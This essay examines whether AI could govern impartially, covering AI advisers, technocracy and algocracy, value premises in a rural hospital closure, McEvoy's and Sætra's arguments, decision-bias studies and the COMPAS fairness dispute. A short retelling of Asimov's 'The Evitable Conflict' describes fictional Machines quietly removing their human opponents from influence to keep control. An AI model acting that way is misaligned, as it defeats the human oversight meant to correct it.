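# Could an AI make political decisions impartially? The proposal, and the objection that values cannot be reduced to logic

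## What is proposed, and what the objection says

Government by artificial intelligence is the idea that a computer system should make some or all of the decisions that politicians and senior officials now make. Supporters point out that such a system belongs to no party, has no career to protect and would gain nothing from a bribe. Critics reply that political decisions rest on moral judgement and empathy, which logic alone cannot supply, and that somebody still has to choose the system's values.

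The idea has a fair amount of public support. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites in *The Perfect Politician*, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. But "replacing politicians with AI" can mean several different things, and an argument that defeats one proposal may not apply to another.

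### Three proposals

An AI that advises officials is the least ambitious version. It forecasts what each option would cost and whom it would affect, and perhaps recommends one. A minister or a council then decides, and answers to voters for the result. (An official who accepts every recommendation has in practice handed over the decision, but the power to refuse is still there.)

AI technocracy goes further. People set a society's goals, and an AI system chooses and enacts the policies that serve them. For example, a parliament might vote for shorter hospital waiting times at no extra cost and leave the system to choose the individual measures. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the thinking behind this in a 1958 Oxford lecture, which Ben Kafka quotes in *The Administration of Things*. Berlin said that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and those are technical,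 "capable of being settled by experts or machines". He was not recommending this approach, and argued that political philosophy exists because people disagree about ends.

In an algocracy, or rule by algorithms, people have little or no part in political decisions, and the AI also sets the goals. The philosopher Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has data on what citizens want but is not bound by it. It judges what justice and the common good require, and which of the citizens' wishes deserve any weight. He means this as a thought experiment to find out what people value in democracy, not as a plan.

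An AI technocracy can easily become an algocracy by accident. If a parliament asks for "a fair health service" without defining "fair", it leaves the AI to decide what fairness means.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope of a government without politics is about two centuries old. Engels, in *Socialism Utopian and Scientific*, credited the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon with foreseeing that rule over people would turn into "an administration of things", and predicted that the state itself would die out once there were no classes left to hold down. Kafka traces the formula to Saint-Simon's disciple Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1822 that the government of things replaces that of men. Comte wanted experts to work out what should be done from the laws of social development, to end arbitrary power, whether held by a king or by a whole people. His version is much closer to the modern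 proposal than Engels's, in which workers run things themselves and need no experts.

Isaac Asimov put computers in the experts' place in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Giant Machines run the world economy, and according to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* they have rid society of unemployment, over-production and war. Then small errors appear. Deseret News (2026) notes that they fall hardest on people linked to the Society for Humanity, a group that wants to take power back. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of influence, because they must not let humanity come to harm and humanity would come to harm without the Machines. Nobody gave them this policy, and the AI technocracy has become an algocracy without a vote.

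Real candidacies have been more modest. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, using the image of a robot in his campaign. Headlines referred to an AI candidate, but grape Japan explained that the candidate was Matsuda himself, who deferred to an AI avatar and promised to rely heavily on AI in running the city. SoraNews24 (2018) suggested that an impartial AI mayor might benefit Tama. Matsuda lost, as he had in 2014, when the vote was 31,828 to 3,509. Developers in Russia and New Zealand built chatbots for similar purposes around the same time. Lechterman calls such programs rudimentary. He writes that voters could question them about their positions but that none had yet won an election. Albania has since appointed a virtual minister.

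In a 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed instead that every citizen have a personal software representative. Each one, as Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy*, would predict how its owner would vote on a bill before parliament. It would draw on surveys, the owner's corrections of earlier mistakes and, if the owner agreed, reading and shopping habits. Adding up the predictions would give an estimate of how the bill would fare if all the users voted on it directly. Hidalgo wants to use software because people run out of time and attention. When Madrid let its residents propose and vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes.

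Lechterman reads Hidalgo's proposal as a plan to reduce or even replace the role of politicians. Hidalgo denies wanting to replace existing democracy and asks only for unofficial, non-binding experiments. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and would make each citizen's AI agent that citizen's political delegate, so that direct democracy could return. Neither scheme depends on an impartial machine, because each agent is supposed to favor its owner.

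### One decision: whether to close a rural hospital

An example helps distinguish the three proposals. A regional health authority runs a small hospital in a remote valley. Patient numbers are falling, staff are hard to find, and the authority must decide whether to close the hospital.

The decision depends partly on a factual question, whether more people would die. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* (Ridha, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that deaths from time-sensitive conditions, such as heart attacks, rose once the extra journey passed a certain length. In one study, an extra drive of under ten minutes was associated with a modest rise in heart-attack deaths that faded after three years, while beyond 30 minutes the rise lasted. The results for emergency patients in general conflict: some studies found more deaths after closures, a Danish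 study found no link, and in England the creation of a large specialised department was associated with fewer deaths.

The hospital's location also matters. Gujral and Basu, in *Impact of Rural and Urban Hospital Closures on Inpatient Mortality*, found no measurable effect on inpatient deaths across all closures. When they separated the two kinds, rural closures raised inpatient deaths by 8.7%, while urban closures still had no measurable effect. An earlier version of the paper put the rural figure at 5.9%, so such estimates are uncertain. Surgery may be an exception. *Changes in surgical quality and access after rural hospital closures* reports no significant worsening of results for American patients whose nearest rural hospital had closed, though their median journey rose from 13.1 to 16.4 miles. *Associations between rural hospital closures and acute and post‐acute care access* reports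 that closures are more common in areas with many minority residents and many people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes.

All of this is uncertain, but better data would help with every bit of it. Now suppose that the data are in. (The figures from here on are invented.) The next emergency department is 45 minutes away. Closing the hospital would lead to two more deaths a year in the valley, and the money saved would pay for a stroke unit in the city that prevents three. The authority still has to answer questions of another sort:

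- Does a death in the valley count exactly as much as a death in the city, or do people who already live far from everything have a special claim?
- Is taking away a service on which people have built their lives worse than never having offered a new one?
- How many people's long drives, to give birth or to visit a dying parent, would outweigh one death?
- Does it matter that the valley has a hospital at all, apart from anything the hospital does for health?

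An answer to any of these questions is a value premise, a statement of what is good, right or more important. A decision needs value premises as well as facts, and different value premises can lead to opposite decisions from the same facts. The premise that the authority ought to prevent as many deaths as its budget allows leads to closing the hospital, while the premise that nobody ought to live more than 30 minutes from emergency care leads to keeping it open.

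Some questions mix the two sorts, such as whether 45 minutes is "too far". Researchers can measure how deaths rise with distance, but they cannot measure how many deaths are too many.

An AI adviser would estimate the deaths and the costs and give these estimates to the authority's board. Under AI technocracy, elected politicians would set the health service's goal in advance, either to prevent as many deaths as possible or to ensure that everyone lives within 30 minutes of emergency care. The system would then decide whether to close the hospital. In an algocracy, the system would also choose between those two goals.

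### How a machine comes to decide

"An AI decides" covers at least three mechanisms, and they differ in where the value premises sit.

The oldest approach is a set of written rules. Officials or programmers might specify that an emergency department should close if fewer than 10,000 patients a year use it and another is within 30 minutes' drive. The program checks whether these conditions are met and applies the rule. In the valley, the nearest alternative is 45 minutes away, so the rule does not require closure. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who objects can identify the rule that led to the decision and the people who wrote it.

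A second method is to maximise a stated objective. Here the designers do not say what to do in each situation. They write down a quantity that they want as large or as small as possible, and the program compares the options. For the hospital, the quantity to make small might be

loss = (*w* × deaths in the valley) + deaths in the city

where *w* is the weight of a death in the valley relative to one in the city. Closing the hospital gives a loss of 2*w*, from the two extra deaths in the valley. Keeping it open gives a loss of 3, from the three deaths that the stroke unit would have prevented. The program therefore closes the hospital whenever *w* is below 1.5 and keeps it whenever *w* is above 1.5. Nothing in the arithmetic tells the designers which *w* to use. If they want the long drives to count too, they have to add another term, and decide how many hours on the road weigh as much as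 one death.

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word. Then people rate its answers or write examples of good ones, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Many models also train on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, but the hospital question has no agreed solution to check against. When a user asks such a model whether to close the hospital, it composes a reply word by word, without anyone having written a rule about hospitals or chosen a value for *w*. The weight the reply gives to remote communities results from the text and the ratings, and it may shift if the user words the question differently.

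The common claim that a computer "only follows logic" is close to true for written rules, where the verdict follows from the rules and the facts. Maximising an objective is more calculation than deduction, but the result still follows once the designers have fixed the formula and supplied the forecasts. The claim describes language models poorly. They can reason, and the best ones produce correct mathematical proofs. Asked about the valley, a language model can set out a valid argument in numbered steps. But its value premises come from patterns in what people wrote and what raters liked. There is no list of axioms to inspect, and no guarantee that the steps on the screen produced the verdict. The algocrat that Lechterman imagines, which forms its idea of justice by reading everything anyone has ever digitised, distantly resembles a language model, not a rule-following program.

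Real systems combine the methods. A language model can run an optimisation program or work under a written list of principles, so it helps to ask which part of any proposed system makes the decisions.

### The objection

In everyday terms, the objection is that you can't run a country by logic, that decisions about people's lives require compassion as well as reasoning, and that whoever builds the AI will put their own values into it anyway.

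That contains four claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

1. **Values do not follow from facts by logic.** Philosophers call this the is–ought gap: no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises. Someone who makes this claim will say that a complete and accurate forecast of deaths, journeys and costs still does not amount to "close the hospital" or "keep it open".

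2. **Values cannot be written as rules or put on one scale.** There are two ideas here. One is that values are not codifiable, meaning that no set of rules, however long, gives the right answer in every case; there will always be a valley that the people who drafted the rules did not foresee. The other is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. If so, "how many long drives equal one death?" has no correct answer for a designer to type in.

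3. **Judging values takes feeling.** On this view, someone who has never been frightened, ill or bereaved cannot properly weigh what the closure would do to the people of the valley, however much information they have about it. The complaint is about the judge, so better rules or better data would not answer it.

4. **Someone must choose the values.** Whether they sit in a rule, in a weight or in the instructions to the people who rate a model's answers, some person or company put them there or let them in. This is a claim about power. A person could think that values are perfectly easy to write down and calculate with, and still want to know who picked 1.5.

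## The argument that an AI would decide better

The two most detailed academic defences of AI in government both start from the premise that governments often choose badly even by their own standards, and ought to use a better way of choosing if one becomes available. Neither defence claims that a machine can work out what is good.

### A duty to consult

Fiona McEvoy, who writes on the ethics of technology, makes the more cautious case in her essay "Political Machines". She begins with the claim, which few people would dispute, that anyone who makes political decisions ought to make them as well as their abilities and resources allow. They have this duty either because they promised to do so on entering office or because governments ought to promote the general good.

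She then borrows a principle from the political philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. His competence principle holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or in bad faith. ("Presumptively" means that a strong enough reason could override the presumption.) It follows that a society ought, again presumptively, to replace an incompetent method of deciding with a competent one.

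McEvoy's argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Political decision-makers have a duty to decide as well as they reasonably can.
2. The duty covers methods as well as effort. If a provably better way of deciding is available, they must adopt it unless they have an exceptional reason not to.
3. Human political judgement is prone to serious errors.
4. AI systems avoid those errors and predict more accurately.
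5. So once an AI system exists that is both accurate and ethically sound, governments have a duty to consult it.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. On McEvoy's view, a minister who has made her best effort may still have failed in her duty if she didn't use a more accurate forecasting program that was available to her. That seems right, since most people would say the same of a doctor who diagnosed by intuition without reading the blood test.

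McEvoy proposes an AI adviser rather than an AI technocracy. She wants ministers to take the system's suggestions seriously and test their own opinions against them, but the ministers would still make the decisions. She says she is not arguing, "at this stage at least", for AI to take over from human government.

The duty also applies only once an ethically sound system exists. Until then, governments may experiment with imperfect systems if they watch for bias, but they are not obliged to. McEvoy does not define "ethically sound" in any detail. She points to work on correcting skewed data and to systems in which the designer specifies the trade-offs between competing goals. But a specified trade-off is a value premise, like the weight *w* on a death in the valley. The condition therefore includes much of what the critics dispute, and a critic could accept the whole argument but doubt that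 anyone will ever agree the condition has been met.

### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020) goes further in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, using three premises to defend AI technocracy itself.

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and finding out what those values are is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should put into effect whichever policies come out best by that test.
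3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

He draws a preliminary conclusion from these premises: AI should have the power to discover and enact policies. But the third premise covers only "certain areas", so the conclusion can cover only those areas, and somebody has to decide whether the future of a rural hospital falls inside one of them.

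Sætra uses a thought experiment to avoid the details of current software. A society discovers a box of unknown origin. People give it information, goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that it achieves the goals they set much better than human experts do, and they have found no major errors so far. Nobody can work out how it reaches its answers, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

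The proposal is hard to reject on the grounds of opacity alone, because politicians already act on advice from economists and epidemiologists whose methods they could not reproduce. Sætra considers five objections: that people need to take part in politics, that they will not regard a government they take no part in as legitimate, that computers should not make decisions affecting human wellbeing, that nobody can see how an AI decides, and that nobody is clearly answerable when it goes wrong. He thinks none of them defeats the proposal, provided that people keep control of the goals and can step in when the system fails. They would need that ability because, as he notes, many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people stopped behaving normally.

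The box leaves out two difficulties that a real system would bring. The first is that companies build real systems for profit, and their designers' assumptions find their way into the product. Sætra acknowledges this and wants close supervision of any AI that people have built. He also argues that if the box really were a mystical device, no group would have reason to object to its rule. That may be so, but then some of the box's appeal depends on its having no maker, and every real AI has one.

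The second question is how anyone would carry out the rigorous tests. A city could let the system run its traffic lights for a month, count the delays and accidents, then switch back and compare. A pension reform takes decades to show its results, and there is no identical country that kept the old pensions to compare it with. A real system would build up a long record on small, repeated decisions and a very short one on the large decisions that people care most about. Trusting it with the large decisions would mean assuming that skill at the small ones carries over. Sætra assumes that AI is superior for the sake of the argument, without trying to show it, and says that readers can consider the paper "null and void" if this never comes true.

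He also says that people would still set the goals, perhaps through a slimmed-down version of today's representative democracy or through new forms of mass participation. He says he is not considering a world in which moral and political values reduce to "the calculus of mathematics and logic". The objection that you can't run a country by logic therefore does not fully apply to his position, since he accepts it for goals. His position depends on whether goals can be cleanly separated from means.

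He concedes that technical questions are political too, and the valley example shows why this matters. Suppose a parliament tells the system to prevent as many deaths as the budget allows. The system closes the hospital, then calculates that pressing the valley's older residents to move to the city would save several more lives a year. Officially this is only a means to parliament's goal, but many people would find it worse than the closure. Parliament could forbid it, because Sætra's box accepts constraints as well as goals, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

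### How poor is human judgement?

McEvoy's third step relies on a long list of psychological findings. In one classic experiment, people thought better of a man described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" than of a man with the same traits listed in reverse order. In another of her examples, researchers found that the best schools in Pennsylvania tended to be small, and the Gates Foundation spent $1.7 billion on creating small schools. The worst schools also tended to be small, because a school's average varies more when it has fewer pupils.

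Her most alarming example is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. The judges had about 22 years' experience on average. They heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and stopped once for a snack and once for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the gravity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

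Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Columbia Business School, in *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011), pointed out that the study could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest, although the finding is popularly taken to show that hungry judges are harsh.

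Other researchers doubted that the judges' state of mind explained the pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned whether the order of cases was random. They obtained data on 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. The original team replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but according to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they did not report whether it was still as large.

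Glöckner thought the effect was too big to be true. A fall from 65% to 5% is a standardised difference of 1.96, more than double the usual threshold for a "large" effect in psychology. But when 23 laboratories jointly tested 2,142 participants to see whether effort depletes mental resources, they found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

Glöckner then simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes. She has a rough time limit for each session, and if the next case looks too long to finish, she leaves it until after the break. In the Israeli data, favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for refusals. With five minutes left before lunch, the simulated judge has time for 46% of the cases that will end in refusal but only 12% of those that will end in approval. Refusals therefore pile up at the end of a session and approvals at the start of the next,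 which produces a curve much like the real one. This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight, a decline still appeared, but it was only about 15% and depended partly on the original team's decision to drop the last 5% of cases in each session from their graph.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed new data from the same setting, covering 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approvals fell from about 60% to around 30%, a much smaller drop than before. The paper tested both criticisms and concluded that neither the presence of lawyers nor the judges' time management was the main cause. It also found that an earlier place in the queue, by making release more likely, made prisoners less likely to end up back in prison. If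 that is correct, the extra refusals late in a session were mistakes even for someone who cares only about reoffending. The finding depends on the order of cases being close to arbitrary, which the critics dispute.

The near-zero figure is therefore a poor basis for any argument about government, and McEvoy is wrong to treat mental depletion as proven. A smaller effect is still quite plausible. It would count in favour of machines because nobody thinks a prisoner's place in the queue should matter, whether they want more prisoners released or fewer. People can recognise inconsistency as a fault without first settling any value premise, and a program that applies a fixed rule does not have it.

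Still, consistency alone does not make decisions good, since a rule that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. The same judges showed no significant difference in how they treated Jewish and Arab prisoners, so they were not inconsistent in every respect. Nor are all machines consistent, since a language model's answers can shift with the wording of the question. There are also simpler remedies than AI, and Meier and colleagues suggest making judges take breaks.

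### Formulas against experts

Better support for McEvoy's fourth step comes from psychological research that began in the 1950s and compares two ways of turning information into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file and forms a judgement. In mechanical prediction, a formula combines the information. The formula is often simple enough for a clerk to work out on paper, such as one that adds points for each previous conviction and subtracts points for a steady job.

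Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas substantially outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts substantially outperformed formulas in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. McEvoy describes the result as a win for algorithms in about half the studies and no difference in the other half, which omits the few studies where experts did better. A government can't know in advance whether its own problem is one where experts would do better, so it would have to run the comparison.

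It is also unclear how far results about patients and students carry over to politics. McEvoy relies here on a paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, after years of disagreeing about intuition, set out what they agreed on. They concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice learning its regularities. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. McEvoy argues that politicians do not, and that algorithms do better than people where the regularities are weak.

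Kahneman and Klein distinguish low-validity environments, where the clues are weak, from zero-validity environments, where outcomes are unpredictable. A formula has an advantage in the first kind because it detects faint patterns and applies them every time, but in the second kind there are no patterns to detect. Kahneman and Klein put long-term forecasts of political events in the second kind. McEvoy quotes this, and then concludes that AI is reliably accurate "in low validity environments like governance". Some questions in governance do have weak but real clues, such as how many people will need a hospital bed next January. But there may be no clues to whether a treaty will still hold in thirty years, and in that case even a very good algorithm would have no advantage over a mediocre minister.

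Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers can score them in the same way as people. One common measure is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that a system gives an 80% chance that heart-attack deaths in the valley will rise in the year after a closure, while an official says 50%. If deaths do rise, the system scores 0.04 and the official 0.25. Lower is better. One question proves little, since a lucky fool can beat a careful forecaster once, but over several hundred questions the averages show who is the better forecaster.

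It is harder to measure how well an AI designs policy. Sætra's main example is the "AI Economist", a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy and found policies that both raised productivity and reduced inequality. He describes such examples as limited and hypothetical. The simulated taxpayers could act only in ways the simulation allowed.

### A better forecast is not a better goal

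All these comparisons require a known outcome to check predictions against. Grove and colleagues could count the formulas' successes because each patient either recovered or did not, and everyone had agreed beforehand that recovery was the thing to predict. No later event can show that "the hospital should close" is true, so nobody can give that claim a Brier score.

Decision theorists usually write the value of an option as a sum over its possible outcomes:

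value of option *a* = Σ *p*(outcome, if *a*) × *v*(outcome)

Here *p* is how likely each outcome is if the government chooses *a*, and *v* is how good or bad that outcome would be. The evidence on formulas and experts concerns only *p*. In a parole case, a formula may well be better than a judge at estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend. But *v* includes how many months of unnecessary imprisonment are worth one prevented burglary, and a parole board could get that badly wrong even if its forecasts were flawless.

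Better values for *p* still matter a lot, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the health authority's board has decided that a death in the valley counts 1.2 times as much as a death in the city. Its officials estimate that closing the hospital would cause three extra deaths in the valley, while the stroke unit would prevent three in the city. The loss is then 3.6 from closing the hospital and 3 from keeping it open, so the board keeps it open. If an AI system correctly forecasts two deaths in the valley instead of three, the loss from closing drops to 2.4, and the board closes the hospital. The officials' error would have led the board to the wrong decision by its own standard, and the AI's forecast prevented that.

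A board that weighted valley deaths at 2 would keep the hospital open even with the correct forecast, and more data on heart attacks would not help anyone to choose between the two boards. (Whether some other kind of reasoning could is the question behind the is–ought gap.)

A machine might get round the disagreement by finding an option that nobody had considered, and supporters could make more of this possibility than they do. Imagine that the system proposes keeping a small emergency unit in the valley with a video link to stroke specialists in the city, at the same total cost, and correctly forecasts no extra deaths in either place. The loss is now zero whatever the weight, and both boards can vote for it. Economists call a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, and Sætra says he would welcome AI technocracy if it brought one. Quite possibly,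 much bad government consists of missing options like this. How often they exist is an empirical question, but closing or changing almost anything makes somebody worse off.

### If nobody can tell which outcome is best

McEvoy recognises that it would be difficult to establish whether an AI system had chosen well. Suppose it recommends closer ties with a formerly hostile government. Some people will call that a step towards peace and trade, and others a dangerous move that will alienate existing allies.

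She suggests testing decisions with counterfactuals, meaning simulations of what would have happened if the government had acted differently. In many cases, she thinks the better result will be obvious, such as peace over war, good schools over bad ones, or higher employment over lower. She admits that people would still have to agree on which simulated world was better, and that sometimes they won't. For those cases, she argues that the system only has to be better than small groups of humans, not perfect, and that if it is hard to tell whether it chose the best option, it must be equally hard to tell that it did any meaningful damage.

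The fallback does not work, partly because "we cannot tell which option is best" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody knows what the alternatives would have led to, in which case the damage is hard to detect but may still have happened. It can also mean that people know the consequences and disagree about how much each one matters. They can then see exactly what is bad about each option, even if they cannot rank the options overall. If the authority closes the hospital, two more people in the valley die each year, and their families will be certain that the decision did harm. The dispute is over whether a benefit elsewhere justified that harm.

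The fallback relies on the lack of a shared standard to excuse the results, which also undermines the argument it is meant to protect. McEvoy's duty applies only to methods that are *provably* better. To prove that a system decides better than a cabinet, somebody has to judge which decisions were better. Where people cannot agree on what counts as better, nobody can prove this, and by her own second step the duty no longer applies.

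Even if nobody has grounds for complaint when a machine picks between two options that are truly impossible to rank, the same would be true of a minister, so this weaker defence gives no reason to prefer the machine. This is less of a problem for McEvoy than for Sætra. McEvoy's ministers would still have a duty to get the best available forecast of how closer ties would affect trade and the old alliances, but they would decide for themselves how much each mattered. Under Sætra's scheme the system has to pick a policy and enact it, so unless citizens have already said how much trade they would give up to keep an ally, the system decides that for them.

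## What impartiality requires

Supporters of AI government can reply that even if the system has to choose the missing weights itself, such as how much trade to give up for the sake of an ally, it will choose impartially. People don't expect that of a minister who could easily lose their seat at the next election.

Impartiality ordinarily means deciding without favouring any person or group for reasons that ought not to count. Determining which reasons ought not to count requires a value premise. John Stuart Mill defined impartiality as responding only to the considerations that ought to influence the case in hand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) cites this definition as apparently circular. Applying it requires already knowing which considerations those are.

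The philosopher Bernard Gert tried to define impartiality without any moral content. On his account, a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may be impartial between her children when she cares for them and between the candidates when she votes, although she does far more for her children than for anybody else's. A serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity is impartial with respect to their religion. Anyone who claims that an AI would be impartial therefore needs to specify towards which group and in what respect.

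People who say an AI could make political decisions impartially usually mean one of four things: that it has no personal stake, that it treats like cases alike, that it gives everyone's interests equal weight, or that it does not favor one view of how to live over another.

### Having no personal stake

A judge with nothing to gain avoids one kind of error but still needs a standard to judge by. A program has no house or political seat to protect, though its owner may have both, which is a separate problem. A coin has no stake in anything either. Suppose a father has promised a family heirloom to his son Phil, then tosses a coin to decide whether Phil or his brother Bill gets it. The toss isn't biased towards either son, but if Bill wins, the father has broken his promise.

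In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that an impartial judge needs sympathy. He observed that a man who is going to lose his little finger tomorrow won't sleep tonight, but will sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. To correct for this, Smith said, people should look at their own interests and other people's "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side. This impartial spectator imagines how each party feels. The economist Amartya Sen stresses that Smith wanted people to consult distant points of view as well as local ones, because neighbours can share a prejudice without noticing it. A language model trained on text from many countries might have some advantage here over a cabinet whose members have similar backgrounds.

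Roderick Firth proposed a more exact version in 1952. On his theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, lists the observer's properties in an online summary:

- omniscient about non-moral facts;
- omnipercipient, meaning able to imagine all those facts vividly and at once, including what each event is like for the people it happens to;
- disinterested, with no particular interests of its own;
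- dispassionate, with no emotions;
- consistent;
- in all other respects normal.

The restriction to *non-moral* facts keeps the theory from being circular. If the observer also knew which acts were right, its approval could not explain what makes them right.

Some of the qualities on this list suit a machine well. It is easy to build a program with no interests or emotions, and one that applies written rules is also consistent. No system is omniscient, but one that makes better forecasts comes closer. Whether a machine could be omnipercipient depends on whether imagining pain requires the capacity to feel it.

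The theory needs the last property, normality, because a being that knew everything, wanted nothing and felt nothing might not react at all to two extra deaths in a valley. Richard Brandt similarly objected that it isn't clear whether a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. The observer's approval and disapproval therefore have to come from its "normal" reactions, but normal people disapprove of different things. A theorist could add that the observer is compassionate and wise, but then "ideal observer" risks meaning only "whoever gets the answer right", and no engineer can build to that specification.

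### Treating like cases alike

A program with a fixed rule would ignore the order in which prisoners' cases were heard. But a court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would also be treating them all the same. Philosophers therefore distinguish equal treatment from treatment as an equal. The second takes account of what people deserve and have a right to, so someone must decide which differences between two cases matter.

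The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years, counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a score below 5, compared with 28% of black defendants.

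Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same thing for black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants with such a score reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from other researchers, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in the program.

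The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that each side could claim to treat like cases alike. ProPublica counts two people as alike if they will behave the same way in future, so a black and a white defendant who will both not reoffend should have the same chance of a low score. Northpointe counts two people as alike if they have the same score, so they should be equally likely to reoffend.

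*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why even a better program usually can't satisfy both sides. The argument uses four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group who will reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

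In an invented example, a program assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. It has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

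A person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Nobody has put a thumb on the scale. With a miss rate of 20%, the program correctly flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and with a precision of 80% it wrongly flags one person for every four it flags correctly. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more wrong flags, and it has fewer non-reoffenders for them to fall on. Chouldechova's formula puts this generally:

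false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If the base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly.

The court could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5%. At the same precision, the program could then flag only 125 people in group A, 25 of them wrongly, and it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Or the court could let group B's rate rise to 20%. If the miss rate stayed the same, the program would flag 160 people in group B wrongly and 160 correctly, so only half its flags there would be correct.

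In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's overall precision of 61% and miss rate of 37% had applied to each race, the formula would give false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a difference that accounts for most of the gap ProPublica reported. The base rates are open to question, however. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%, although correcting it had little effect on the false-positive and miss rates. The data also record arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from the police.

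Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition, calibration, is that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Scores can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a human parole board as well as to software. Software may be easier for outsiders to check, since ProPublica was able to get the COMPAS scores through a public records request.

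Relaxing the demand for exact equality between groups helps. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that in tests on 18 real datasets, tolerating small differences between groups left plenty of models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. This works best when the groups are similar. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, find that the further apart the base rates are, the less fair a system can be for the same predictive power. They also prove that a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one, even when the base rates are equal.

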